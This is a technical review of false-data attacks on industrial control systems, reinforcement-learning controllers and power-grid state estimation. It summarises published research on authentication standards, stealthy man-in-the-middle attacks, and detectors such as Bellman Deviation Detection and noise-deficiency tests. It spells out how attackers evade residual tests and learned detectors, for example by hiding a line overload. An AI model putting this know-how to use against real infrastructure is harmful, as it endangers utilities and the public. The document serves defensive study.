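A GOOSE trip message contains little more than a yes or no, so a sender can compute the authentication codes for both answers before a fault occurs. *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems* (2023) proposes this to meet a target of 1 to 2 ms. The sender must also guess the timestamp, but an approximate one is enough because receivers typically accept messages for more than 100 ms. Precomputing codes doesn't work well for measurements, which are hard to predict. For sampled values, the 2026 framework instead avoids repeating the computation over the large part of each message that stays the same.

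### Four standards compared

Electricity and water utilities use the DNP3 protocol to communicate with remote sites, including to collect readings for a control room or data historian. With its Secure Authentication extension, a remote controller that receives an important command replies with a random challenge. The control room computes a code from the challenge and the command, and the controller acts only if the code is correct. A replayed answer fails because the next challenge is different.

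OPC UA connects factory equipment to control rooms, databases and cloud services, so a machine learning model is more likely to receive its data through OPC UA than directly from a relay. The two ends identify themselves with certificates, agree on temporary keys, and then attach an authentication code and a sequence number to every message. They can also encrypt the data.

| Standard | What it protects | Added delay | Keys | Old equipment |
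|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecOC | Selected vehicle messages, including freshness in Profiles 1 and 3; no encryption | Computing a code at each end; a wait after restarts or long gaps | The sender and all receivers usually share a secret key | Needs new software, but older ECUs can still read the data if the code travels separately |
| IEC 62351-6 | Fast substation messages | Shared-key codes replaced RSA signatures, which took several milliseconds to check | Groups of devices share secret keys | Needs relays that can compute codes fast enough |
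| DNP3 Secure Authentication | Commands and changes to settings; readings are optional; no encryption | One extra exchange for each challenge | A long-term key renews temporary session keys | Works over old serial links if both ends support it |
| OPC UA | All messages in a session, if the operator turns security on | A slow exchange at the start, then a code for each message | Each application has a certificate | Often needs a gateway in front of older devices |

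The DNP3 row matters most for a learning system, because the standard requires authentication for commands such as opening a breaker but leaves it optional for ordinary data. A utility can therefore authenticate every command and still supply its models with unprotected readings. OPC UA can protect the readings, but it also has a mode with no security, and an OPC UA gateway protects only the data it sends onward. If an old controller sends unprotected readings to the gateway, an attacker between the two can change them, and the gateway will then send the false values with valid authentication codes.

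DNP3's extra challenge-response exchange is acceptable when an operator switches a pump, even over a slow radio link, but would be impractical for a relay that must act within 4 ms. A sender can avoid the exchange by attaching an authentication code based on an earlier challenge and an increasing sequence number.

Shared keys are quick to use but awkward to manage. When a workshop replaces a car's brake controller, the new unit needs the right keys. When a utility replaces a relay, every device that communicates with it needs the right keys too. Certificates remove the need to distribute secret keys to every pair of devices, but someone has to renew them, and an expired certificate can cut off a plant's data.

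*Beyond Ethernet* (Wiemer, Mutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that SecOC has been used in "hundreds of millions of automotive systems" over more than a decade. This figure doesn't show how many of a car's messages carry authentication codes or which SecOC profile they use.

SecOC runs mostly in software, and Fraunhofer IPMS's *CANsec* warns that it can put a heavy load on an ECU's processor. CANsec, a planned alternative for the newer CAN XL bus, works at a lower level of the network, but its specification was still unfinished in December 2025. Wiemer and colleagues propose reusing MACsec, a long-established standard for Ethernet, instead of waiting for CANsec.

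### Valid codes on false readings

None of these schemes helps once an attacker has taken over the sender, because the sender then attaches valid codes and fresh counters to false readings. The attacker doesn't have to steal the key to do this. Storing the key in a tamper-resistant chip therefore won't prevent the attack, although it stops the attacker from copying the key and using it elsewhere.

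Shared keys increase the number of devices an attacker can use to forge a message. If a brake controller, a dashboard display and an entertainment system all hold the key for wheel-speed messages, an attacker who captures the entertainment system can forge wheel speeds. The 2025 paper on multicast authentication explains that MACsec and CANsec have the same weakness when several receivers share a key. Both protocols stop replay by outsiders, but a receiver can't tell which member of the group sent a message.

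Manufacturers can limit the damage by giving each type of message its own key and installing it only in the ECUs that need it. Digital signatures would prevent forgery by receivers. But AUTOSAR notes that a sender can't truncate a signature the way it can truncate a message authentication code, and even a compact 64-byte signature would fill eight classic CAN frames.

Attackers are targeting industrial controllers directly, according to *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published in August 2026. The attackers search for poorly protected controllers that are reachable from the internet, then gain access with AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. These scripts can read and write a controller's memory, settings and control program. The targets include old S7-200 models, current S7-1500 models and safety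 controllers, and the most affected sectors include energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing.

This is the kind of access an attacker would need to make a controller report a false tank level. The agencies don't describe anyone doing this, and they judge that the activity is probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. However, the attackers have already written to controllers' data blocks, possibly as a test. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) adds that the US government had earlier warned of Iranian hackers targeting exposed industrial systems from several manufacturers, including Siemens.

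Some of the controllers had default passwords or little authentication, so plant owners can improve security considerably without new protocols. The agencies tell them to take controllers off the internet, install security updates, turn on password and write protection, and look for writes outside maintenance periods. They also recommend checking firmware against a trusted copy and looking for changes in the control program, which could reveal a controller that sends false readings with valid codes. If an attacker changes only the stored values, these checks may find nothing, and another level gauge connected to a different controller would be more useful.

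## A false plant shown to a reinforcement-learning controller

An attacker inside a controller, or on an unprotected link to it, can send more convincing data than replayed readings, which cannot respond to new commands. If the attacker has learned how the plant behaves, they can simulate its response to each command. The controller's commands then go to this false plant, while the attacker controls the real one.

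### Learning instead of recording

Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, analysed this attack on a simple linear plant:

$$X_{k+1}=aX_k+U_k+W_k$$

Here $X_k$ is the plant's deviation from its target at step $k$, $U_k$ is the command, $W_k$ is random noise, and $a$ is the share of the deviation that carries over to the next step. The controller has the true value of $a$, but the attacker does not. For the first $L$ steps, the attacker only reads the commands and measurements, and finds the estimate $\hat{a}$ that fits them best. The attacker then takes over the traffic in both directions, sends harmful commands to the plant, and sends the controller false readings $V_k$:

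$$V_{k+1}=\hat{a}V_k+U_k+\tilde{W}_k$$

$\tilde{W}_k$ is new noise with the same variance as the real noise. Because the formula includes the current command, any physical watermark in that command also appears in the false readings.

To detect an attack, the controller subtracts $aV_k+U_k$ from each new reading. In normal operation, the residual is only noise. During the attack, it is $\tilde{W}_k+(\hat{a}-a)V_k$, so the only evidence is the attacker's estimation error multiplied by the previous reading. The detector averages the squared residuals and raises an alarm if the average differs from the noise variance by more than a tolerance $\delta$.

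Suppose the noise variance and the average squared false reading are both 1, and $\delta$ is 0.1. An estimation error of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the average. The error has to exceed 0.32 before the alarm goes off, so an attacker who believes $a$ is 1.3 when it is 1 is not detected.

Such a rough estimate does not take long to make. Khojasteh and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the attacker deceives this detector with a probability of at least

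$$1-\frac{2}{(1+\delta\beta)^{L/2}}$$

where $\beta$ is 1 divided by the average squared false reading. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\beta=1.1$, the formula guarantees nothing for the first 13 steps of watching, but it gives 75 per cent after 40 steps and 99 per cent after 100. At one reading every 15 minutes, 100 steps take 25 hours.

They also derived an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success that holds for any learning method and rises with the information the attacker gains about $a$. The bound is loose in one of their examples, where $a$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9. For an attacker who has learned nothing, the bound is 69 per cent, but guessing zero would succeed only 37 per cent of the time.

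In simulations, an attacker who learned from 8 steps did better than one who recorded 20 steps and replayed them in a loop. This is probably because the loop repeats the same 20 noise values, whose mean square differs from the true variance by more than 0.1 about three times in four. A replay of several days' readings wouldn't have this problem, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of learning.

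Plants with many variables are harder for the attacker to learn. The attacker also can't learn how a part of the plant behaves if the controller's commands never set that part in motion. The controller can add random noise to its commands, which lowered the attacker's success in the simulations. However, Khojasteh and colleagues warn that strong noise can sometimes speed up the attacker's learning.

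### How much an imperfect copy reveals

Averaging squares is a crude test. In a follow-up paper, *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) calculated how quickly any test could detect the attack. In the example above, an estimation error of 0.1 would never trigger the variance alarm, but the best possible test would detect the attack with 95 per cent confidence after roughly 920 readings. Halving the error would quadruple that number. Since the squared error shrinks in proportion to the time spent watching, an attacker has to watch for about twice as long to stay hidden twice as long. A controller can shorten the detection time with stronger commands but, as with a watermark, it has to use them constantly. If the attacker learns the plant perfectly, no test of the readings can detect the attack.

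*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) applied a related attack to a simulated fluoride-dosing process. The attacker adds a signal to the controller's commands, predicts its effect on the fluoride level, and subtracts that prediction from the sensor readings. If the attacker's model is wrong by 5 per cent, 5 per cent of the effect remains in the readings. Doubling the fluoride concentration would move the reported value by about 5 per cent before the controller reacted. Raising it by a tenth would move the reported value by only 0.5 per cent, which sensor noise could hide.

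The researchers compared a cumulative-sum detector, like the one tested on the robot, with PASAD, which learns how a sensor's readings normally relate to earlier ones. The cumulative-sum detector sometimes caught smaller model errors than PASAD did, but it was less consistent and needed retuning whenever the noise level changed. Neither detector raised false alarms, but this is weak evidence because the researchers set the thresholds just above the highest scores in attack-free runs and used the same sequence of random noise throughout.

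There is little evidence that real attackers work this way. Mattos and colleagues reviewed 30 incidents at water and wastewater facilities and found no definitive proof of systematic learning, although some intruders had stayed in a network for a long time before causing disruption.

### Values instead of a model

The detectors based on $a$ need an accurate model of the plant, which many controllers trained by reinforcement learning do not have. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward. A model-free agent learns how good each action is in each state of the plant, but does not learn to predict what the plant will do next.

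It stores these estimates in a Q-function. $Q(x,u)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $u$ in state $x$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The value $V(x)$ of a state is the Q-value of the best action there. The Bellman equation links the value of one state to the values of the states that can follow it:

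$$Q(x,u)=\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,u)\,\bigl[r(x,u,x')+\gamma V(x')\bigr]$$

For each possible next state $x'$, the equation adds the immediate reward $r$ to the discounted value of $x'$ and weights the sum by the probability $p$ of reaching $x'$.

Suppose an agent controls a water tank and receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends at 2.0 m and 0 for each step that ends at 1.9 m. The discount factor is 0.9. Once the level reaches 2.0 m the agent can hold it there, so that state is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. At 1.9 m, running the pump raises the level to 2.0 m 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise heavy demand keeps it at 1.9 m. The Q-value of running the pump is then

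$$0.8\,(1+0.9\times 10)+0.2\,(0+0.9\times 9.76)=9.76$$

Running the pump is the best action at 1.9 m, so 9.76 is also the value of that state.

### Bellman Deviation Detection

A false plant that behaves differently from the real one will not satisfy this equation. Rani and Franceschetti use this to detect attacks in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They first proposed their algorithm, Bellman Deviation Detection, in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

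After every step, the algorithm calculates the temporal-difference error, which is the Q-value the agent had learned minus what the step turned out to be worth:

$$d=\hat{Q}(x,u)-r-\gamma\hat{V}(x')$$

The hats mark the agent's learned estimates. In the tank example, $d$ is −0.24 when the pump raises the level and 0.98 when it does not. In normal operation these errors average zero over many steps. If the attacker wrongly estimates that the pump succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the errors under the false plant average about 0.12.

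The algorithm keeps a separate average for each pair of state and action. It discards pairs that have come up too rarely for their averages to settle, takes the largest remaining average (ignoring its sign), and declares an attack if this exceeds

$$(1+\gamma)\bar{\epsilon}$$

where $\bar{\epsilon}$ is an upper bound on the error in the agent's Q-values. Even without an attack, the Q-value can be wrong by $\bar{\epsilon}$ and the discounted value of the next state by $\gamma\bar{\epsilon}$, so the averages can lie this far from zero. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\bar{\epsilon}=0.05$, the threshold is 0.095.

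Rani and Franceschetti call the shift caused by the attacker's wrong model the value drift. In the tank example with a 70 per cent estimate, the drift is 0.12. The agent's own errors can raise or lower this by up to 0.095, so the average may be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.22, and the alarm may or may not go off. If the attacker's estimate is 60 per cent, the drift is 0.24 and the average is at least 0.15, which is above the threshold.

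Guaranteed detection therefore requires the smallest drift of any pair, $\Phi_{\min}$, to satisfy

$$\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\bar{\epsilon}$$

which is 0.19 with these numbers. Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition, because the agent's errors have to be small compared with the attacker's. The agent can't measure its own error exactly, so engineers have to estimate an upper limit. If they cautiously double it to 0.10, the required drift also doubles, to 0.38.

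The condition uses the smallest drift, although the algorithm uses the largest average. The guarantee therefore holds whichever pairs come up during the attack, but the condition is very strict. If an action always has the same result in some state, an attacker who sees it once can copy it perfectly, so the smallest drift is zero. This seems to apply to the two end states in Rani and Franceschetti's simulation, which the agent can never leave. The algorithm still detected the attack in that simulation, so in practice it can work without the guarantee.

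### Who has learned more

The attacker's error shrinks with watching and the agent's error shrinks with training, so the outcome depends on how long each has learned. If the attacker watches for $t_b$ steps, the agent's required training time grows in proportion to

$$t_b\,\frac{(1+\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

If the attacker watches for twice as long, the agent needs about twice as much training. Rani and Franceschetti prove that no detection algorithm can improve on this linear growth, and that it is the same for detectors that have a model of the plant.

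However, the fraction depends heavily on the discount factor, rising from about 9 when $\gamma$ is 0.4 to 3,610 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The simulation used 0.4, which gives a reward ten steps ahead a ten-thousandth of its full weight. An agent that discounts future rewards this heavily would be a poor choice for a reservoir that takes hours to fill, and one that plans further ahead would need far more training to detect the same attacker.

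In the simulation, an agent moved along a line of 11 positions and earned the highest reward at the centre. It could step left, step right or stay, but its moves went as intended only 60 per cent of the time. In the main demonstration, the agent trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker watched for 1,000. The largest average stayed below the threshold without an attack and settled above it during one. Rani and Franceschetti then varied the agent's training time and the attacker's watching time, running 1,000 trials for each combination. A straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low ones, as the theory predicts.

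A plant owner can't rely on keeping a head start over an attacker. Once an agent has finished training, its error stays the same while a hidden attacker keeps learning. If the agent keeps training during operation, it risks learning from the false plant.

### Long averages and equal values

All these guarantees apply only as the number of observations grows without limit. In the tank example, after 100 visits to the same pair, chance alone moves the average by about 0.05, half the threshold. Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 2,400 visits.

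The algorithm also needs a limited list of states. A plant with four sensors, each divided into 20 levels, has 160,000 states, and most would occur too rarely to count. Rani and Franceschetti leave continuous measurements and neural-network controllers to future work, so the method does not yet cover a controller like the robot arm's.

They prove that a late start by the attacker does not change the long-run result, but it can greatly delay detection. Suppose the tank's agent has accurate Q-values and has averaged a year of normal operation before an attacker with the 60 per cent estimate begins. The new errors have to outweigh the old ones, so at the same rate of visits the average takes more than seven months to pass 0.095. Restarting the average every week would avoid this delay but leave fewer observations to average. An intermittent attack is harder to detect for a similar reason. If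 the attacker is active a quarter of the time, the drift has to be four times as large, or 0.76 instead of 0.19.

Another weakness is that the algorithm checks only values. If the agent assigns the same value to a level 10 cm too high as to one 10 cm too low, false readings that swap the two leave the average unchanged.

The algorithm also needs a reward for every step, which may not be available or trustworthy once the agent is in use. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) assume that an attacker who controls the observations can also manipulate the reward. In the tank, the agent can calculate the reward from the reported level, so the attacker can't set the reward independently of the level. An attacker who could do so, and who had the agent's Q-values, could choose rewards that kept every temporal-difference error at zero. A reward from a separate sensor that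 the attacker can't reach would be much more useful, because it would depend on the real plant.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also show that false observations can be harmful even when their statistics are perfectly normal. In their example, a system starts in state A a third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time. The attacker always reports A as B, and reports B as A half the time. The agent still receives A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, but two thirds of the reports are wrong. They conclude that software defences alone may not be enough, and that the hardware and the wider system may also need defences.

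### Systems built from several models

Other components in the system can block an attack on a learned model or make it worse. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three complete driving programs in a simulator. They placed printed patches in the scene and left the camera data unaltered, but the results also matter for false data. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. Patches designed to steer it off course, tested on two of the programs, changed the model's predicted path, but the car stayed on course because GPS-based rules or the low-level steering controller overruled the prediction.

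When the researchers switched off the GPS rules in one program, the steering attack succeeded. In the other program, it still failed, probably because of the steering controller. The rules protected the car partly because the attacker could not alter the GPS data. An attacker on the vehicle's internal network might be able to change both GPS and camera data, which would make the rules a weaker check.

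Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, study how an attacker would choose between several such models. They describe a car as a state machine, a set of modes with rules for moving between them. Its modes are stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking, and each can use different models and sensors. In every mode, the attacker has some probability of forcing a chosen action, and otherwise the car behaves normally. Choosing which action to aim for in each mode then becomes a reinforcement-learning problem for the attacker.

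Suppose the attacker wants the car to stop and can push it from lane keeping into decelerating or parking with equal ease. If the attacker can then force a stop with probability 0.8 per step from decelerating but only 0.2 from parking, decelerating is the better route. The paper says that the attacker favours the route with the *smaller* probability, but this seems to be a slip, since it contradicts the paper's own definition. If the car uses engine data while decelerating and GPS while parking, the best input to alter during lane keeping depends on a weakness in the handling of engine data, even if lane keeping uses no engine data.

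The effect of a false obstacle also depends on the car's normal behaviour. A cautious car may slow down, but one programmed to keep moving may overtake the obstacle. The attacker would then have to make several lanes appear blocked.

An engineer who tests each model separately would miss these effects. But Choi and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress, and its car is an illustration without measured attack probabilities. They assume that the attacker has the complete state machine and that a failed attack leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, although in practice it could trigger some third action. They leave defence to future work, including how to redesign the state machine so that a weakness in one mode is harder to reach from the others.

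## False measurements in power-grid state estimation

Contradictions between sensors exposed many of the partial replays in the water networks. Power-grid control centres routinely check for such contradictions during state estimation, which combines overlapping readings from across the grid into one consistent estimate of its condition. In 2009, researchers showed that an attacker who knows the equations used in state estimation can falsify several readings together so that no contradiction appears. Others have since trained detectors to catch falsified readings that state estimation misses, and generative models to evade those detectors.

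### Fitting one state to many readings

A grid consists of lines and of buses, the points (such as substations) where lines meet. Power flows along a line when the alternating voltage at one end runs slightly ahead of the voltage at the other, a gap that engineers express as an angle. With the voltage angle at every bus, the control centre can calculate the flow on every line. Most meters measure power instead of angles, so it has to work backwards from the readings. In a linear approximation called the DC model, the readings are

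$$z=Hx+e$$

Here $x$ contains the $n$ unknown angles, $z$ contains the $m$ readings and $e$ contains the meters' random errors. The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on each angle, and follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more readings than unknowns, so the control centre chooses the angles that fit them best by weighted least squares:

$$\hat{x}=(H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

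The matrix $W$ gives accurate meters more weight. The control centre then computes the residual $z-H\hat{x}$ and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold.

Suppose two identical lines run side by side from a power station to a town. Meters 1 and 2 measure the flow on each line, and meter 3 measures the station's total output. If one unit of angle sends 1 MW down each line, $H=(1,1,2)$, written as a column. With equally accurate meters, the estimate is

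$$\hat{x}=\frac{z_1+z_2+2z_3}{6}$$

Readings of 51, 49 and 100 MW give an estimate of 50 MW. The readings that would fit this estimate exactly are 50, 50 and 100 MW, so the residual is $(1,-1,0)$, with length 1.41 MW. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 MW, a threshold of 2.45 MW gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. These readings pass because their residual is shorter than the threshold.

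### An attack that leaves the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, considered an attacker who picks a shift $c$ in the angles and adds to the readings exactly what that shift would have produced, $a=Hc$. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_{\text{bad}}=(H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z+Hc)=\hat{x}+c$$

and the new residual is

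$$z+Hc-H(\hat{x}+c)=z-H\hat{x}$$

The attack shifts the estimate by $c$ but leaves the residual unchanged. A lower threshold would not help, because the control centre tests the residual.

In the example, a shift of 5 requires adding $(5,5,10)$ to the readings. The table compares this with adding 5 MW to meter 3 alone:

| Added to the readings | Estimate | Residual | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
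| Nothing | 50 | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | Passes |
| (5, 5, 10) | 55 | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | Passes |
| (0, 0, 5) | 51.67 | (−0.67, −2.67, 1.67) | 3.21 | Alarm |

The change to meter 3 shifts the estimate by only 1.67 and changes the residual by $(-1.67,-1.67,1.67)$, a vector of length 2.89. With other random meter errors, the test would catch the change about three times in four.

An attacker might do more harm by subtracting from the measurements. If each line can safely carry 55 MW but is carrying 58 MW, subtracting $(5,5,10)$ lowers the estimate for each line to about 53 MW and hides the overload.

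Protecting one meter prevents this attack. If the attacker can't change meter 1, the first entry of $a$ must be zero. The first entry of $Hc$ is $c$, so $c$ must also be zero, and no undetectable attack exists. Adding 5 and 10 to the other two readings would still shift the estimate by 4.17, but would also change the residual by a vector of length 4.56, which the test would almost always detect.

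### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs $H$ and control of the right meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in a longer journal version with the same title, point out that both are hard to get. $H$ depends on the grid's layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations, so the attacker has to break in or alter the readings on their way to the control centre.

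They also prove that an attacker who controls any set of more than $m-n$ meters can always construct an undetectable attack. In the example $m-n$ is 2, so controlling all three meters is enough.

On a large grid, an attacker may need to falsify far fewer meters, because each angle affects only nearby readings. In simulations of a standard 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually had to falsify 10 meters to put a chosen error into the estimate of one chosen angle. A bus with three lines would account for that number, with six meters at the ends of the lines and four measuring the power entering or leaving the bus and each of its three neighbours.

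The DC model is less accurate on large grids, where an attack computed from it may leave a visible residual. An attacker who knows the full nonlinear equations and the current state can avoid this by adding to each reading the difference between the values that the false and true states would produce.

### From a false estimate to a false decision

A diagram in Kundur's lecture *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* shows the state estimator alongside load forecasting, contingency analysis and optimal power flow. Contingency analysis simulates the loss of a line or generator and checks whether the rest of the grid could cope. Optimal power flow calculates the cheapest generator settings that keep every line within its limits.

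Suppose either line to the town can carry 110 MW in an emergency. The two lines together are carrying 116 MW, but the false estimate is 106 MW. Contingency analysis then wrongly shows that one line could carry the full load if the other failed, so the operator sees no reason to reduce the flow. A forecasting model that uses the estimated demand passes the error into the next schedule, and it may also learn the error if engineers retrain it on the same records. A learned controller that sets generator output from the estimated state will set it for the wrong state.

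False readings can also prompt an operator to issue a command that the attacker wants to alter. Sun, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems Using Long-Short Term Memory Autoencoders*, describe such an attack on an emulated 2,000-bus grid in Texas. The attacker falsifies measurements so that the operator resends the generator settings. The attacker then lowers those settings in transit and falsifies the next measurements to show the settings the operator wanted. Real output falls, and opening a line could then overload others.

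### Why researchers added learned detectors

The residual test checks whether the readings fit some state of the grid, but not whether that state is likely. If the town usually uses 60 MW at four in the morning, an estimate of 110 MW for that hour can still fit the readings perfectly. A detector trained on past readings could flag that estimate.

Learned detectors do well against attacks of the form $a=Hc$. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) tested five detectors, all trained on such attacks, on a simulated 14-bus grid. Four had an F1 score of at least 0.989. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are real, and a perfect detector scores 1.) The same four scored 0 when a neural network generated the false readings.

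Small attacks are also hard to detect. In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study shifts for which $Hc$ is almost zero, so that changing the readings by no more than meter noise can cause a large error in the angles. They warn that AI-based forecasting and dispatch can keep moving the grid's operating point, which makes small false changes easier to mistake for normal ones. However, an attack that barely changes the readings also barely changes the estimated flows on metered lines, which should limit the harm.

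*Pseudo-Feature Padding* (Riya, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) used four simulated grids to test false readings designed to evade a particular detector. An ordinary neural network caught 30 to 40 per cent of the attacks, and training it on similar attacks raised this to between 59 and 64 per cent. Adding extra inputs with random but realistic values raised the detection rate to between 92 and 96 per cent.

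The attacker in these tests knew the model and its training data but not the extra inputs. Filling those inputs with zeros instead of random values worked about as well, at 93 to 95 per cent, so most of the gain seems to come from the attacker not knowing the inputs, and little from the randomness. Riya and colleagues leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

### A generated attack against ten detectors

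Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, tested attacks against detectors on a larger scale. Their own attack, PCGAN, needs much less knowledge than the $a=Hc$ attack. The attacker has the past and present readings of the captured sensor sites and can change only those sites' readings. The attacker does not know the grid's layout, the state estimator or the detectors.

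PCGAN first fits two linear relations to past readings, one between voltage angles and the power delivered, and one between voltage levels and reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. A generator network then generates changes to the live readings. Its training penalises changes that break the two relations, and a second network penalises results that don't resemble normal operation.

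The researchers compared PCGAN with seven other attacks on a simulated 300-bus grid with 87 sensor sites. They took a year of hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator, and spread it across the buses using artificial demand patterns. They tested the attacks against ten detectors. Seven were graph neural networks, which use the connections between buses, and three of those also checked the readings against the physics of the grid. The other three detectors were two kinds of decision-tree model and a neural network for sequences. The researchers trained all ten on labelled examples of normal operation and of all eight attacks, and set the thresholds for a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

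The physics checks made a large difference against simple attacks. One of the rivals, which scales the captured power readings by a random factor, evaded an ordinary graph network about 90 per cent of the time but evaded the version with physics checks only 5 per cent of the time. PCGAN usually evaded both kinds:

| Sites captured | Evaded the learned detectors | Evaded a residual test | Misplaced demand |
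|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 87 | 82.4% | 81.2% | 16.1% |
| 26 of 87 | 87.9% | 89.7% | 19.7% |
| 52 of 87 | 88.6% | 91.3% | 22.8% |
| 87 of 87 | 78.3% | 81.9% | 30.6% |

"Misplaced demand" is the sum of the absolute errors in estimated demand at every bus, as a share of total demand. It averaged 22.3 per cent, or about 4.1 GW. The errors almost cancelled out across the grid, so estimated total demand was wrong by about 30 MW on average, and a check on the total would probably miss the attack.

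On average, the ten detectors caught about 16 per cent of PCGAN's attacks, with a false alarm rate of 5.4 per cent. The best one, a graph network with physics checks, caught 26 per cent. These low detection rates are serious because the detectors had been trained on examples of PCGAN's attacks. A detector trained only on PCGAN might do better, since the training for these ten also covered seven other attacks.

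Islam and colleagues score stealth and impact together by multiplying the misplaced demand by the share of attacks that evade detection. PCGAN's mean score was 18.69 per cent, against 5.61 per cent for the next-best method, RL-iGAN, which generates complete sets of readings.

That lead depends heavily on how many sites the attacker controls. When the attacker controlled every site, the scores were 23.93 and 22.40 per cent, but with fewer sites RL-iGAN scored close to zero. Its high score with full control is misleading, because the detectors caught about 88 per cent of those attacks and the score was high only because the distortion was enormous. RL-iGAN's misplaced demand averaged 150 per cent of all the demand on the grid, which an operator would almost certainly notice.

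PCGAN's advantage with partial access is more convincing. But the researchers did not simulate the dispatch decisions that would follow, so the results do not show whether PCGAN would overload a line or cause a blackout.

### Readings with too little noise

Generated readings can contain too little random error to look real. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to produce the average reading for given conditions, and averaging removes most of the meters' random errors. For the two lines to the town, it might produce 53, 53 and 106 MW, which fit an estimate of 53 exactly. Real meters almost never agree so well, but the usual residual test accepts the generated readings because it has only an upper limit.

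Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, added a lower limit to the usual residual test. Their test uses the squared length of the residual, with each reading scaled by its meter's normal error. On a simulated 14-bus grid, this value was typically about 40 in normal operation, and the usual test raises an alarm above 57. Three kinds of generated attack had medians between 2 and 10. On a 118-bus grid, the normal value was about 355, and the attacks had medians between 8 and 16.

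The new test flags the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent of normal values. It caught 89 to 99 per cent of the attacks with a false alarm rate of about 4 per cent, while the usual test caught at most 5 per cent of them. It needs no examples of attacks and takes less than a microsecond once the control centre has estimated the state. One of the three attacks was the method behind RL-iGAN, the runner-up in the PCGAN contest. The test caught 92 per cent of these attacks on the smaller grid and 99 per cent on the larger one.

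It would probably do much worse against PCGAN and the original attack $a=Hc$, which both add changes to live readings and so leave their noise in place. An attacker who generates complete readings could try adding artificial noise to them. Liu, Wu and Liu have not yet tested such an attacker, but they checked whether stopping the generator's training early would leave enough error in its output to evade detection. They found no stage at which the attack evaded both the upper and the lower limit.

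The test's detection rate also depends on how the meters' errors are distributed. On the 14-bus grid, it detected over 99 per cent of attacks of one type when the errors followed a bell curve, but 76 per cent when large errors were more common and 70 per cent when the errors of different meters were correlated.

### After an operator switches a line

When an operator connects or disconnects a line, $H$ changes and so does the normal pattern of readings. In the 14-bus tests of the *Topology-Transferable Detection* paper, a detector trained on raw readings had an F1 score of 0.750 on the grid layout used for training and 0 on the others.

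The squared length of the residual is more stable. If the estimator has the current layout and the meter errors follow a bell curve, its distribution without an attack depends only on $m-n$, the number of spare readings. Liu, Wu and Liu therefore trained a small network in one layout to classify readings as normal or attacked from this number alone, and used it in other layouts without retraining. Its mean F1 score in the new layouts was above 0.98 on each of four test grids. On the 14-bus grid, ten examples each of normal and attacked readings were enough to train it, and a version that needed no attack examples scored 0.97.

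The attacks distorted the state estimates despite their small residuals. On the worst-affected line of the 14-bus grid, the median error in the estimated flow was 4.9 MW, about 16 per cent of the flow, compared with 0.3 MW in normal operation.

Correlated meter errors are again a problem. They lowered the F1 score of the version without attack examples to about 0.64. This could matter in practice because meters in one substation may share equipment, and a fault in that equipment would affect all their readings.

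### Simulated grids and assumed access

All of these tests used simulated grids, and nearly all used artificial attacks for both training and testing. According to *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026), this is because utilities treat their measurements as commercially sensitive, and real attacks are rare and concealed. The detectors that failed when the attack changed from $a=Hc$ to generated readings show that a high score against known attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch a new one.

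Razzaque and Hira compared 20 generative models on a 14-bus grid, and each evaded the residual test at least 86.6 per cent of the time. Attackers who knew less of $H$ were measurably easier to detect. On a 30-bus grid, a scaling error cut the evasion rate of some models from about 55 per cent to under 2 per cent. An extra correction step raised it to 100 per cent, but this step uses all of $H$ to turn the generated changes into the form $Hc$, so the 100 per cent rate mostly repeats the 2009 result.

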